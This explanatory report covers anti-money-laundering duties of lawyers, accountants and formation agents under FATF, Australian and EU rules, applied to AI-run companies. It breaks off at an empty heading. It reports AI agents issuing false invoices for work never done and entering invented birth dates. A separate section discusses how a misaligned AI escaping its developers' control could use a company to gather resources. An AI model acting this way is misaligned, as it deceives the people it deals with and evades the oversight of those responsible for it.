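# Lawyers, accountants and formation agents as anti-money-laundering checks on AI-run companies

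## What gatekeepers do, and what an AI-run client is

Anti-money-laundering law relies on private businesses to look into their own customers. Banks do most of this work, but in many countries the duty also falls on lawyers, accountants and the firms that set up companies for others, because criminals often need one of them to get a company or a house. People in the field call these professionals gatekeepers. Their services give access to companies, trusts, property or accounts, and they can refuse a client or report one. The United States imposes few such duties on them. The drafters of these rules had little reason to consider how a gatekeeper should treat a client whose instructions come from software, with no human in charge. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions such as sending messages, filing forms or making payments, now raise that question.

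### Money laundering and why it needs companies

The United Nations drugs and crime office, UNODC, defines money laundering as the processing of criminal proceeds to hide their illegal origin. The standard description has three stages. In placement, the money enters the financial system, for instance as a bank deposit. In layering, launderers move it around until its link with the crime is hard to trace. The Law Society of NSW's *Overview of AML/CTF*, a guide for solicitors in the Australian state of New South Wales, gives the example of layering through a solicitor's trust account, which holds clients' money. In integration, the money is spent on houses, luxury goods or more crime. In real cases, the stages can overlap. UNODC describes "money mules" who pay drug cash into bank accounts in small amounts and then send it to a shell company (one with no real business) as payment for services,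 combining placement and layering. It estimates that 2 to 5 percent of world GDP, or $800 billion to $2 trillion, is laundered each year, but acknowledges that the secrecy of laundering makes any estimate difficult.

A company is useful to a launderer because it is a legal person. It can own a flat, hold a bank account and sign a contract in its own name, so the launderer's name stays off the deed. It also provides an explanation for incoming money, since companies routinely receive payments against invoices that no outsider reads. One company can also own another in a different country, and each company added this way makes more work for an investigator.

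Building such a chain takes some skill. MoneyWeek's *The dark secret of global finance* quotes the UK's National Crime Agency as saying that criminals can launder only limited sums by themselves before they attract attention, and that a "professional enabler" often supplies the complexity that keeps them anonymous. The agency also thought that the vast majority of these professionals had high integrity and that some who help do so unknowingly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international anti-money-laundering standard, likewise holds that gatekeepers may help knowingly or unknowingly. FATF's *Horizontal Review of Gatekeepers’ Technical Compliance Related to Corruption* (2024) covers lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and "trust and company service providers", FATF's term for formation agents and similar firms.

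### From first email to certificate

Suppose a furniture importer asks a formation agent, a business that sets up companies for others, to form a company that can rent a warehouse and employ two people. In a country that applies the FATF standard, the agent must carry out customer due diligence before it forms the company. *Legal Professionals as Dirty Money Gatekeepers* (Tilahun, 2020) lists the steps: identifying the client and verifying their identity, identifying the beneficial owner, understanding the nature and purpose of the relationship, and monitoring the relationship for as long as it lasts.

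So the agent writes back to ask for her passport and a proof of address, and checks both. It also asks who will own the shares. She will hold 60 percent, and a holding company abroad will hold the other 40. That answer is not enough, because the agent has to follow the chain of ownership to a beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. Here, that turns out to be the importer's brother. If a lawyer abroad held the brother's shares for him, that lawyer would be a nominee, a person who holds shares or an office in name while someone else decides. Nominees are legal in many countries and have honest uses, including privacy, but the agent would still have to identify the person behind the nominee.

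The agent then records the company's purpose. The importer expects to buy from two factories and sell about €400,000 of furniture in the first year. Later monitoring depends on this record. If the company receives €3 million in consultancy fees in its second month, its activity no longer matches its file.

With the file complete, the agent drafts the company's constitution, enters the directors, the shareholders and an official address on the registry's form, and submits it. The registry issues a certificate of incorporation, in many places within a day or two, and the company exists. A lawyer may already have written the agreement between the siblings and will probably look over the warehouse lease. An accountant registers the company for tax and keeps its books. Each of them may owe due diligence duties of their own, as does the bank that opens the account. In a US state the form also has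 to name a registered agent, the person or firm that receives lawsuits and official letters for the company, and the firm that files the form often sells this service as well. (In many places the importer could also file the form herself and meet no formation agent at all.)

If the agent suspects the money is criminal, it must send a suspicious transaction report to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects and analyses such reports and passes the useful ones to investigators. The agent may not tell the client about the report, which is known as "tipping off", because the client could then move the money or destroy records before anyone acts. Tilahun classes reporting and record-keeping as active cooperation with the state, and due diligence as the relatively passive part of the job. The distinction matters for AI-run companies because a professional could complete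 the due diligence paperwork correctly and still see nothing that calls for a report.

### Three clients

The importer wrote her own emails, but an AI agent could have written them for her. How much that would matter depends on who controls the agent.

In the simplest case, a human is in charge. The importer has told an AI agent to get her a company, she follows what it does, and she can stop it. For due diligence, she is the client and the software is her assistant. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, an office shop run by a version of the company's Claude model. The model found suppliers and set prices, but Anthropic gave it no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before it bought anything.

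A client may instead have a human who is in charge in name only. The importer's passport is genuine and she owns the shares, but an AI agent decides what the company buys, whom it hires and where the money goes, and she does not follow any of it. She is much like a nominee, except that an AI makes the decisions instead of another person. The nearest real examples come from Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports co-founder Lukas Petersson's claim that these businesses run without a single human decision-maker. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, the AI agent Luna hired two full-time workers, whose formal employer is Andon Labs. But Andon Labs runs the shop openly, as an experiment, and can presumably switch Luna off, so a human is closer to being in charge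 than Petersson's claim suggests.

The distinction between these two clients is not sharp. For example, an owner who approves forty payments a day without reading them is formally in charge but may not be in practice.

The remaining possibility is a client with no human behind it, either because no living person decided to found the company or because none is left who could stop it. Registries generally ask for names, so the papers will probably name someone, but that person does not exist or does not know about the company. A company could also end up this way if its only owner died or abandoned it and the AI agent kept trading. Some legal scholars argue that American company law already makes companies without human members possible, and the first reports of AI agents forming companies have appeared.

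In an AI-run company, an AI agent makes the decisions, whatever names appear on the papers. The company may have a human in name only, or no human behind it at all. These are very different clients for a gatekeeper, because only the first has a real person whom somebody could find and question.

### Why an AI system outside human control would want a company

An AI system is not a legal person in any major jurisdiction, so it cannot own a server, sign a lease or employ anyone. A company can do all of this. A company would therefore be worth more to an AI system that had escaped its developers' control than to a launderer, who already has legal capacity and wants to hide behind a different name. Through a company, the AI system could rent the computers it runs on, pay people to do physical work, and hold property under contracts that a court would enforce.

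*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises in Japanese why Andon Labs opened Pion, its platform for autonomous businesses, to outsiders. According to this summary, the company's first simulated business began as part of a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and its makers' main concern was whether an AI could gather real-world resources by running a business. With human oversight and a well-behaved model, such businesses might make goods cheaper. But a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could spend its earnings on its own aims. Andon Labs also concedes that large numbers of unattended businesses would bring more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to be in place first.

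The argument assumes an AI system with lasting aims of its own and the competence to pursue them through a business. People have measured the competence, at least.

### How well AI agents run a business

So far AI agents have been better at setting up a business than at making it profitable. They have done best with vending machines. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that AI agents made all the business decisions, while people restocked the machines for a fee. Anthropic's shop lost money in its first phase. In the second, which Anthropic described in December 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, but the agents still needed a great deal of human support. Some of it was support a lawyer might have given. The AI shopkeeper and the AI "CEO" above it were ready to fix a price in advance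 for a large purchase of onions, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also once announced that a staff member had become chief executive, based on votes it had no evidence for.

By June 2026 Petersson doubted that humans could do much better than an AI agent at running a vending machine, but his own company's simulation suggests otherwise. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average final balance of about $15,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, a figure that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats. The simulation includes hostile suppliers and failed deliveries, so it is probably a harder business than a fridge in a friendly office, where Petersson may be right.

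A café in Stockholm, which Andon Labs handed to an agent named Mona in April 2026, shows the split between setting up a business and trading. Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. Sales were still low in November, when Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days the cost of running the AI model matched or exceeded the takings. An AI system that had to pay for its own computing could not survive on those takings, even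 without rent or wages.

Agents that start from nothing do no better. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and used up around $2,800 in computing costs. One of them, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it never did. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Suspicious transaction reports exist to flag conduct like this false invoicing, which the model carried out under an ordinary commercial instruction.

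The most recent test used stronger models and stricter rules. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026) lists fifteen real online businesses that AI agents devised and ran, all of which lost between $18 and $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, and that together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742 before computing costs. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the sales. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, mainly because it spent little and sold nothing. The trial was short, at three days in the holiday season, and many human founders would also have lost money.

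These losses are only partly reassuring. They suggest that an AI system could not yet support itself for long by running an honest business, but a company can hold property and sign contracts without making a profit, and a launderer's shell company may never sell anything. Gatekeepers deal with the administrative side of a business, the emails, forms and answers to questions, and Mona handled a good deal of that.

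The models in the December test handled the forms differently. By Faisal's account, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates when it signed up for services. Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity", and Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf. Each business started with a US bank account and a debit card, so the test does not show how any of the three models would have responded to a bank's identity checks.

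## The case for gatekeepers: the FATF standard

Since 2003 FATF has required its members to impose anti-money-laundering duties on lawyers, accountants, formation agents and real estate agents. FATF has no direct power over these professions. Governments agree the standard at FATF and must then write it into their own law, which more than 205 jurisdictions have committed to do, by FATF's count. Assessors evaluate the results. A country that does badly can end up on a public list of jurisdictions "under increased monitoring", often called the grey list, which tends to make foreign banks warier of doing business there.

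The list seems to work on some countries. FATF listed Iceland in 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and asked each to supervise gatekeepers better, among other things. By 2024 all three had some of the most complete gatekeeper rules of any FATF member. The threat of being listed is presumably weaker for a country whose banks other countries depend on.

### Why FATF binds professionals as well as banks

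Banks already check their customers, so requiring professionals to check them too needs justification. FATF's argument starts with the credibility that professionals can lend to criminals. When a lawyer forms a company and opens its bank account, the bank may assume that the lawyer has vetted the client, and the seller of a house may assume that the bank has. If the lawyer has not, both the bank and the seller may be relying on a check that nobody did.

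Property sales can also get much less scrutiny than financial transactions, particularly when the buyer needs no loan and so avoids a lender's questions. Companies are also common in corruption cases. FATF cites a World Bank and UNODC review of 150 known cases of large-scale corruption, 128 of which involved shell companies. The review's count does not show how many of the people who formed those companies knew what they were for.

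FATF, like the National Crime Agency, believes that most professionals are honest, and its case for gatekeepers depends on this. A crooked lawyer can fill in a due diligence form as easily as an honest one. But an honest lawyer who has to ask where the money comes from may notice that the answer makes no sense. Without that duty, the lawyer has little reason to raise such an awkward subject with a paying client.

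The duties can also help after a crime. Due diligence leaves a record of who owned the company and who gave the instructions, which investigators in another country can request. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge to convict a professional of money laundering, and FATF argues that this is harder where professionals are poorly regulated. A lawyer who had no duty to ask questions can more plausibly claim ignorance.

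How well this works in practice is less clear. In a 2022 report, FATF found that gatekeepers generally had a "poor to very poor" understanding of their financial crime risks and regularly failed to reduce them. FATF treats this as a reason for stricter rules, but a sceptic could argue that the rules change little. The finding cannot show which view is right, because almost half of the 120 jurisdictions in the report had not applied the required duties to gatekeepers.

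### The work that triggers the duties

FATF (2012) adopted the current Recommendations in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026. The standard includes interpretive notes, which contain much of the important detail. Most of the duties are set out for banks and other financial institutions, and Recommendations 22 and 23 extend them to other businesses. For a lawyer, Recommendation 22 therefore determines when due diligence is required, and Recommendation 10 what it consists of.

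Recommendation 22 has a separate list of activities for each profession:

| Profession | Work that triggers due diligence |
| --- | --- |
| Lawyers, notaries and accountants | Buying or selling property; managing a client's money, securities or bank accounts; organising contributions to create or run a company; creating, operating or managing companies and trusts; buying or selling businesses |
| Formation agents and similar firms | Forming companies; acting as a director, secretary or partner, or supplying one; providing a registered office or business address; acting as a trustee or nominee shareholder, or supplying one |
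| Real estate agents | Buying or selling property for a client |

(Casinos and dealers in precious metals and stones are on the list too, but they matter little for AI-run companies.)

Under this list, due diligence duties depend more on the work than on the job title. A lawyer owes no due diligence when defending a client in court, but does when helping the same client form a company. Formation agents often have no professional qualification, so FATF defines them purely by the services they provide. By that definition, an online service that forms companies for customers should also count.

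FATF's list covers buying a warehouse but not leasing one, so a lawyer who reviews the furniture importer's lease is probably outside it. So is an accountant who only keeps the company's books. Countries may go further than FATF requires, and some do.

A gatekeeper must carry out the checks when it takes on a client, and again if it becomes suspicious or doubts what the client told it earlier. If it cannot complete them, it must turn the client away or end the relationship, and consider filing a suspicious transaction report. The duty to refuse is probably the strongest part of the standard against a client whom nobody can identify, because it applies whenever the checks are incomplete, even if the gatekeeper has no evidence of a possible crime to report.

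### Finding the beneficial owner

When the client is a company, the interpretive note to Recommendation 10 sets out the search for its beneficial owner in three steps:

1. Identify any human who ultimately has a controlling ownership interest.
2. If nobody does, or if there is doubt that the owners are really in control, identify any human who controls the company by other means.
3. If neither step produces anyone, identify the senior managing official, the human who holds the top management post.

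What counts as a controlling interest depends on the company, but countries can set a threshold, and many use 25 percent.

The furniture company is an easy case. The importer owns 60 percent, and her brother owns 40 percent through his holding company. Both stakes are above 25 percent, so the formation agent identifies both siblings and takes reasonable steps to verify their identities.

Now suppose the brother owns only half of the holding company and a friend owns the other half. Each man's indirect share is half of 40 percent, or 20 percent, which is below the threshold. On ownership alone, the importer is the only beneficial owner. But the brother may also have lent the company its starting capital, under an agreement that lets him appoint and dismiss the directors. He then controls the company by other means, so he belongs in the file whatever his shareholding. Arrangements like this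 rarely appear in a public register, so the agent mostly has to ask about them and rely on getting an honest answer.

Years later the importer retires and sells the company to its thirty employees in equal shares. Each now holds about 3.3 percent, and they have no agreement on how to vote. Nobody controls the company through shares or in any other way, so a gatekeeper that takes it on as a client identifies the managing director instead. It does so because it looked for a beneficial owner and found none, and the managing director does not become one by being named. A gatekeeper may not skip this search just because a chain of holding companies is tedious to follow.

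With this last step, the file on almost any company can name a human. The drafters could reasonably assume that whoever held the top post also managed the company, but this may not be true of an AI-run company.

### People who act for the client

If the importer's office manager sends the emails and signs the forms for her, the interpretive note to Recommendation 10 also requires the formation agent to identify the manager, verify that identity, and verify that the company has authorised the manager to act for it. A board resolution or a power of attorney would normally be enough proof of authorisation.

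The ownership search would miss the office manager, since she owns and controls nothing. But she is the person the agent deals with, and if she were an impostor, a perfect record of the shareholders would not help. The duty to identify her also gives investigators a second person to question.

However, the rule refers to persons. If an AI agent sends the emails, there is no passport to check, and the wording leaves unclear whether the gatekeeper should look for a human behind the messages or treat them as coming from the company itself. Video calls have also become a less dependable way to check human representatives, a problem FATF discusses in a paper on AI and deepfakes.

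### Reporting, internal controls and privilege

Under Recommendation 20, a bank must promptly file a report with the financial intelligence unit if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or are linked to terrorist financing. The phrase "reasonable grounds" is meant to cover people who avoid forming a suspicion by not thinking about the evidence they have. The duty applies to transactions of any size, including those a customer attempted but did not complete.

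Recommendation 23 applies the reporting duty to gatekeepers in a narrower form. Lawyers and accountants have to report only when they engage in a financial transaction for a client as part of the work listed in Recommendation 22. Their due diligence duty starts earlier, when they prepare for such a transaction. Formation agents have to report suspicious transactions connected with the activities listed for them, which include forming companies. In every case, the suspicion has to concern crime or terrorist financing, so a client who merely seems odd does not trigger the duty.

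Lawyers are also exempt from reporting what they learn in circumstances covered by professional secrecy or by professional privilege, the legal protection of confidential communications between lawyer and client. Each country decides what these cover, but FATF expects them normally to include what a lawyer learns while working out a client's legal position or representing the client in court proceedings. For example, if a client facing a fraud charge tells his defence lawyer where the money went, the lawyer need not report it. The exemption is much less likely to apply if the same client asks another lawyer to put €2 million into a new company and cannot explain where the money came from, although the line between legal advice and help with a transaction can be hard to draw.

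The standard also softens the reporting duty in two ways. Countries may let lawyers and accountants send their reports to their own professional body, as long as that body cooperates with the financial intelligence unit. And when a lawyer tries to talk a client out of breaking the law, this does not count as tipping the client off.

FATF also requires internal controls: a compliance officer, careful hiring, staff training and an independent audit of the whole system. It designed these controls for banks, and they suit sole practitioners poorly. FATF accepts that small firms may find the audit difficult but says countries can scale it down, as several have.

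### What governments have to do

Recommendation 24 requires governments to make sure that their authorities can quickly obtain accurate, up-to-date information on who owns and controls the companies formed in their country. FATF tightened this in 2022. Companies must know their own beneficial owners, and a public body must also hold the information, for instance in a register, unless the country has an alternative that works as efficiently. Nominees must either hold a licence or disclose that they are nominees and whom they act for.

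A register complements the work of gatekeepers but doesn't replace it. The register mostly contains what companies have declared about themselves, whereas a formation agent can ask the client why the company is structured as it is. It is also useful to know if the agent's file and the register differ.

Recommendation 28 requires a supervisor to monitor whether gatekeepers comply and to be able to punish those that do not. The supervisor can be a government agency or a professional body such as a bar association. It must also keep criminals out of the profession and concentrate on the firms with the highest risk. FATF notes that a single country can have hundreds of thousands or even millions of gatekeepers, far more than it has banks. A supervisor that cannot identify the riskiest ones may not get to them for years.

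### The 2024 scores

In July 2024 FATF published its review of how closely each member's law followed the main parts of Recommendations 22, 23 and 28. It did not score Recommendation 24. For each of the four professions, it scored due diligence, record-keeping, extra care with politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions, such as ministers), reporting, internal controls, the ban on tipping off, and supervision.

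The average score was 74 percent. Luxembourg and Portugal scored 100 percent and Malaysia 99, and more than half of the members scored over 80. The United States, China and Australia scored zero, South Korea 5, Israel 27, Brazil 42 and Mexico 48. Those seven members produce just over half of the world's GDP, so the average overstates how much of the world economy the rules cover.

A zero means that national law imposed none of the scored duties on any of the four professions. Money laundering was still a crime in all three countries that scored zero, and some lawyers there may have checked their clients anyway. FATF worked from documents and did not examine whether the rules had any effect, and it gave no extra weight to the more important requirements. Luxembourg's 100 percent therefore shows that it has the right laws, but not how well its formation agents apply them.

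The review showed that privilege has not stopped governments from regulating lawyers. The four professions' average scores were all between 73 and 77 percent, and FATF called the belief that lawyers face fewer rules "simply false". Countries that regulate gatekeepers nearly always include lawyers. The scores do not cover whether lawyers then file many reports.

The results for formation agents are more worrying where AI-run companies are concerned. A formation agent is often the first professional to deal with the people behind a new company, and sometimes the only one before the company exists. Formation agents scored 63 percent on due diligence, the lowest of the four professions, compared with 71 percent for accountants. The lowest score of all, 60 percent, was for supervisors' powers.

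Thirty of the 35 FATF members with completed evaluations had taken further steps to regulate gatekeepers since their last evaluation. FATF evaluated the United States again in 2026, but the largest known change since the review has been in Australia.

### Australia's reform

Australia's anti-money-laundering rules covered banks and casinos for years but left out lawyers and accountants. Parliament passed an amendment act in 2024, and the new duties took effect on 1 July 2026, so Australia's zero is out of date. The duties apply to lawyers, accountants, conveyancers (who handle the legal side of property sales), real estate professionals and dealers in precious metals and stones when they provide services the law designates. Dynamic Business' *New anti-money laundering laws could get your business fined over privacy, too* lists duties that closely follow FATF's: verifying clients, identifying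 who ultimately controls companies and trusts, watching for suspicious activity, and keeping records and a formal compliance programme.

The change is also large for AUSTRAC, the agency that supervises the regime and receives the reports. Before the start date, it expected the number of businesses it regulates to grow from around 19,000 to close to 100,000. The newly regulated businesses had until 29 July to enrol.

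Cost is the obvious worry for small firms. AUSTRAC's February briefing, *Cost to small business* (2026), gives the government's estimate that a business with a turnover below A$200,000 would pay A$4,460 to set up its programme and A$6,020 a year to run it. The annual cost alone would be at least 3 percent of its turnover. AUSTRAC expected its free starter kits, which contain a ready-made compliance programme, to reduce the initial cost to around A$1,300. About A$800 of the annual cost would go on customer due diligence, and over six times as much, A$5,180, on training, checks on the firm's own staff and updates to the programme.

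These sums are small compared with the harm. If all roughly 80,000 new businesses paid A$6,020 a year, the total would be about A$480 million, though larger firms will pay more. AUSTRAC's *Enrol now and meet your obligations* puts the cost of financial crime to Australia at up to A$82 billion a year. The reform would pay for itself if it prevented 1 percent of that. But much of this crime would be invisible to lawyers and accountants, and nobody yet knows what share their checks will prevent.

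Early reports suggest that firms have found the rules hard to apply. *A complete guide to the AML/CTF reforms for lawyers* (Neilson, 2026) reported that many law firms were still grappling with the law when it took effect. One difficulty is tracing ownership. In *AML obligation gaps* (Tse, 2026), Kaan Yuksel of the compliance firm Visibl observes that a trust can have eight or nine parties, and that working out whom to verify takes almost a corporate lawyer's grasp of commercial structures. Yuksel's business benefits from such worries, but the point is plausible. A suburban accountant with a family trust as a client now has to do work that once fell to specialists.

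Some businesses do not know whether the law applies to them. AUSTRAC wrote to an association of finance brokers on 21 July, but three months later the association was still waiting for a position on whether its members were covered (Martin, 2026, *Broker body still waiting on anti-money laundering answer*). The checks also create a new liability, because firms now have to collect and protect sensitive personal information about their clients. Dynamic Business reports that businesses with turnover under A$3 million can be fined under the Privacy Act as well.

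In August, AUSTRAC requested information from businesses that seemed to be providing regulated services without having enrolled. By late September it was sending compulsory notices to produce information and documents. David Chambers, a lawyer quoted in *AUSTRAC turns up AML/CTF heat on lawyers* (Taylor 2026), took these notices as a sign that law firms must now be able to prove their compliance, not just assert it. Within days of the notices, AUSTRAC issued its first fines, of up to A$21,840 for companies and A$4,368 for individuals (Tse 2026, *AML/CTF*). They went to accounting, real estate and jewellery businesses that had failed to enrol. That is the easiest breach to detect, since AUSTRAC only has to compare its list with the businesses that are visibly trading. Finding out whether an enrolled firm asks its clients good questions means reading its files, and with close to 100,000 businesses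 to supervise, AUSTRAC will be able to do that for only a small share of them.

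## The European rules that bind professionals to report

Since the early 2000s, lawyers in the European Union have had the anti-money-laundering duties that Australia imposed on its lawyers in 2026. The EU's first anti-money-laundering directive, in 1991, covered banks and other financial firms. A second, in 2001, added lawyers, notaries, accountants, auditors, tax advisers and estate agents, and a third, in 2005, added formation agents. The fourth, Directive 2015/849, required governments to set up central registers of beneficial owners. A 2018 amendment extended the rules to some crypto businesses.

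A directive sets goals that each government must meet through its own national law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) cites the resulting differences between national rules as the main reason for replacing the current system. A regulation needs no national version, so lawyers and formation agents in every member state will find their duties in the same text.

### What applies now and what changes in July 2027

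Until 10 July 2027, professionals in the EU follow the national laws based on Directive 2015/849. From that date the Regulation applies instead, and International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) still gave the same start date in mid-November. (Football agents and professional football clubs, which the Regulation also covers, have until July 2029.)

A companion law, Directive 2024/1640, sets out what governments must do about registers, financial intelligence units and supervisors. A companion regulation created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt. AMLA writes the detailed standards, and it took over the European Banking Authority's work on money laundering on 31 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *2026 AML/CFT consultations*. From 2028 it will also directly supervise some high-risk financial firms that are active in at least six member states, according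 to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA publishes its final report on draft ITS on cooperation* (2026). Law firms and formation agents will stay with their national supervisors, which for lawyers can be their own professional body.

Most of the duties already exist under the current directive. A table at the end of the Regulation matches the directive's articles on due diligence, refusal, reporting and legal advice with the articles that replace them. A lawyer who would have to report a client in 2028 would therefore probably have to report the same client today.

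The current directive's ownership test covers holdings above 25 percent, and the new test will also cover holdings of exactly 25 percent. Four friends who each own a quarter of a company will all be beneficial owners by shareholding under the new test, though none of them is under the current one. Nominee directors and shareholders will also have to tell the company whom they act for, and the company will have to pass this on to the central register and to any gatekeeper carrying out due diligence.

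Mondaq's *AMLR ahead* reports that new clients will come under the new rules from July 2027, while gatekeepers update existing files in order of risk. AMLA does not expect them to redo every file by that date. The Regulation allows at most one year between updates for higher-risk clients and five years for everyone else. A gatekeeper who accepts an ordinary-looking client early in 2027 might therefore not update the client's file until 2032, unless the client's circumstances change.

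### Who has duties, and for which work

Article 3 binds auditors, external accountants and tax advisers in all their professional work. This is broader than FATF's list, which leaves out accountants who only keep a company's books.

Article 3 binds lawyers and notaries only when they act for a client in a financial or real estate transaction, or help a client plan or carry out the kinds of transactions on FATF's list. It also names crypto-assets and foundations.

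The phrase "real estate transaction" may cover the furniture importer's warehouse lease if the lawyer acts for her in it. Estate agents who arrange a letting have anti-money-laundering duties if the rent is €10,000 a month or more.

The definition of a formation agent closely follows FATF's, so it should also include a website that sells companies. If a professional is employed by a firm, the duties fall on the firm.

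### What a gatekeeper has to find out

The European rules require due diligence in much the same situations as FATF's standards do. The European list includes any one-off transaction of €10,000 or more and any help with creating a company, however small.

Article 19 adds one more trigger that could matter for AI agents. A gatekeeper must carry out the checks if it doubts whether the person it is dealing with is the client or is authorised to act for the client. A formation agent who wonders who is writing the importer's emails would have to look into it, even without any sign of a crime.

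The checks resemble FATF's but are more specific. For a human client, the gatekeeper needs all names, the date and place of birth, nationalities and an address. For a company, it needs the legal form, the addresses, and the names of the legal representatives and any nominees. The gatekeeper must also understand why the client wants the service and, where necessary, ask about the economic rationale, the expected amounts, and where the money comes from and will go. It must check whether sanctions apply to the client or its owners, and whether any of them holds a prominent public position.

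Gatekeepers must also compare what the client tells them about its owners with the central register. If the two differ, the gatekeeper generally has to report the mismatch to the register within 14 days, say whom it considers the real beneficial owner, and explain why. There are exceptions for spelling mistakes and similar errors. The importer's formation agent therefore helps to correct the register.

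The gatekeeper must also check anyone who claims to act for the client, as under FATF's standard. AFME, a trade body for financial firms, objected to an earlier draft of AMLA's standard because neither the draft nor the Regulation defined a "person purporting to act" for a customer. AFME was concerned about how much checking banks would have to do.

Without a definition, the rule is as unclear as FATF's wording on how to treat an AI agent that writes on the importer's behalf. Article 22 lists the information to collect for humans, legal entities, trustees and other organisations with legal capacity, and software is none of these. The formation agent could conclude that there is no representative to identify, or it could treat whoever operates the software as the representative. The text does not settle which reading is correct, but the second seems closer to the rule's purpose because it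 identifies someone who can answer questions.

### The ownership arithmetic

Under Article 51, gatekeepers looking for a beneficial owner have to examine both ownership and control. An ownership interest means 25 percent or more of the shares, votes or other ownership rights, such as a right to profits. Where someone owns shares through other companies, the basic method is to multiply the percentages along each chain and add the results.

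Suppose a woman owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of the client. She owns half of that 60 percent, or 30 percent of the client, so she is a beneficial owner. If she owned only 40 percent of the holding company, she would own 24 percent of the client, just below the 25 percent threshold.

She would still be a beneficial owner of the client. When ownership and control sit at different levels of the chain, Article 54 applies a special rule instead of multiplying the percentages. Control through ownership requires at least half the shares plus one, so a holding company with 60 percent of the client controls it. Anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company that controls the client is a beneficial owner of the client, and she owns 40 percent of the holding company.

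Article 54 also makes a person who controls a holding company a beneficial owner of any company in which the holding company directly owns 25 percent or more, however small the person's indirect stake is when the shareholdings along the chain are multiplied.

| Person's share of the holding company | Holding company's share of the client | Product | Beneficial owner through this chain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
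| 50% | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 40% | 60% | 24% | Yes, because the holding company controls the client |
| 51% | 30% | 15.3% | Yes, because the person controls the holding company |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | No, unless the person has control by other means |

In the last row neither shareholding gives control, since exactly half is one share too few, and multiplication decides.

The importer's brother owns exactly half of the holding company, so he is not a beneficial owner on shareholding alone. If his friend sold him a single share, he would control the holding company and become a beneficial owner, although his indirect stake would still be about 20 percent.

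The gatekeeper also has to look for control by other means, regardless of the arithmetic. Under Article 53, the right to appoint or remove most of the board always counts as control, so the brother's loan agreement would make him a beneficial owner anyway. Veto rights and the power to decide how profits are distributed also count. Informal agreements, nominee arrangements and family relationships may count, depending on the facts.

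Only a human can meet these tests, so an AI agent that decides where a company's money goes cannot be a beneficial owner under Article 51, even though it has real influence over the company. The importer who no longer follows what her AI agent does would remain a beneficial owner, because Article 53 defines control as the *possibility* of imposing decisions, and she could still impose hers. The formation agent's file would correctly name her and would not mention the AI agent.

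The European Commission may lower the 25 percent ownership threshold for risky categories of company, normally to 15 percent or less. It must decide by July 2029 which categories need this. A lower threshold would reveal more minor shareholders but would do little to show whether any of them runs the company.

### Identifying a client at a distance

The European Union's Regulation gives gatekeepers two ways to verify a client's identity. The client can submit a passport or other identity document, which the gatekeeper supplements where relevant with information from independent sources. Or the client can use an electronic identity that meets the EU's standards at the "substantial" or "high" level of assurance. According to *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026), AMLA's draft standard contains common rules for both methods and for alternative ways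 of taking on clients online.

A gatekeeper may take on a client it has never met, but it must consider the extent of remote contact when it assesses the client's risk. The Regulation's examples of higher-risk factors include unusual circumstances and "new or developing technologies", but not remote contact. In context, "new or developing technologies" seems to concern the products and services on offer more than how a client makes decisions.

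Electronic identities should help most against a client with no human behind it. An AI agent might be able to produce a convincing picture of a passport, but an electronic identity at the higher levels of assurance ties the client to a particular person whose identity someone has already checked. It helps much less with the importer who identifies herself honestly and then lets her AI agent run the company, because it confirms only that she is who she claims to be.

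### When a gatekeeper must refuse

Article 21, like FATF's standard, requires gatekeepers to refuse a client when the checks are incomplete. They must also keep a record of the refusal, which could help investigators if the same client later appears elsewhere. Lawyers, accountants and tax advisers are exempt from the duty to refuse while they assess a client's legal position or represent the client in litigation. Without this exemption, a person accused of fraud might struggle to find a defence lawyer.

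A gatekeeper need not refuse a client solely because it cannot find a beneficial owner. If it finds none, or doubts that it has found the right person, it records this and checks the client's senior managing officials instead, as under FATF's standard. It must identify all of them and verify their identities, unless doing so might alert the client to its doubts.

A company that has no beneficial owner, or could not determine one, must also state this and justify it. According to the Regulation's introductory text, some entities have no beneficial owner, for instance because nobody holds an ownership interest in them or can ultimately control them.

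If a company has no human behind it, the result may depend on its managers. The Regulation defines senior managing officials as natural persons who are executive members of the management body or are responsible for the company's day-to-day management. An AI agent cannot formally fill this role, even if it does all the work. If a company had no beneficial owner and no human manager, the gatekeeper would have nobody to identify. The Regulation does not expressly cover this case. The cautious reading is that the gatekeeper cannot complete its checks and has to refuse. If the papers name a human director who does nothing, the gatekeeper can complete this step.

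### Reporting and answering the intelligence unit

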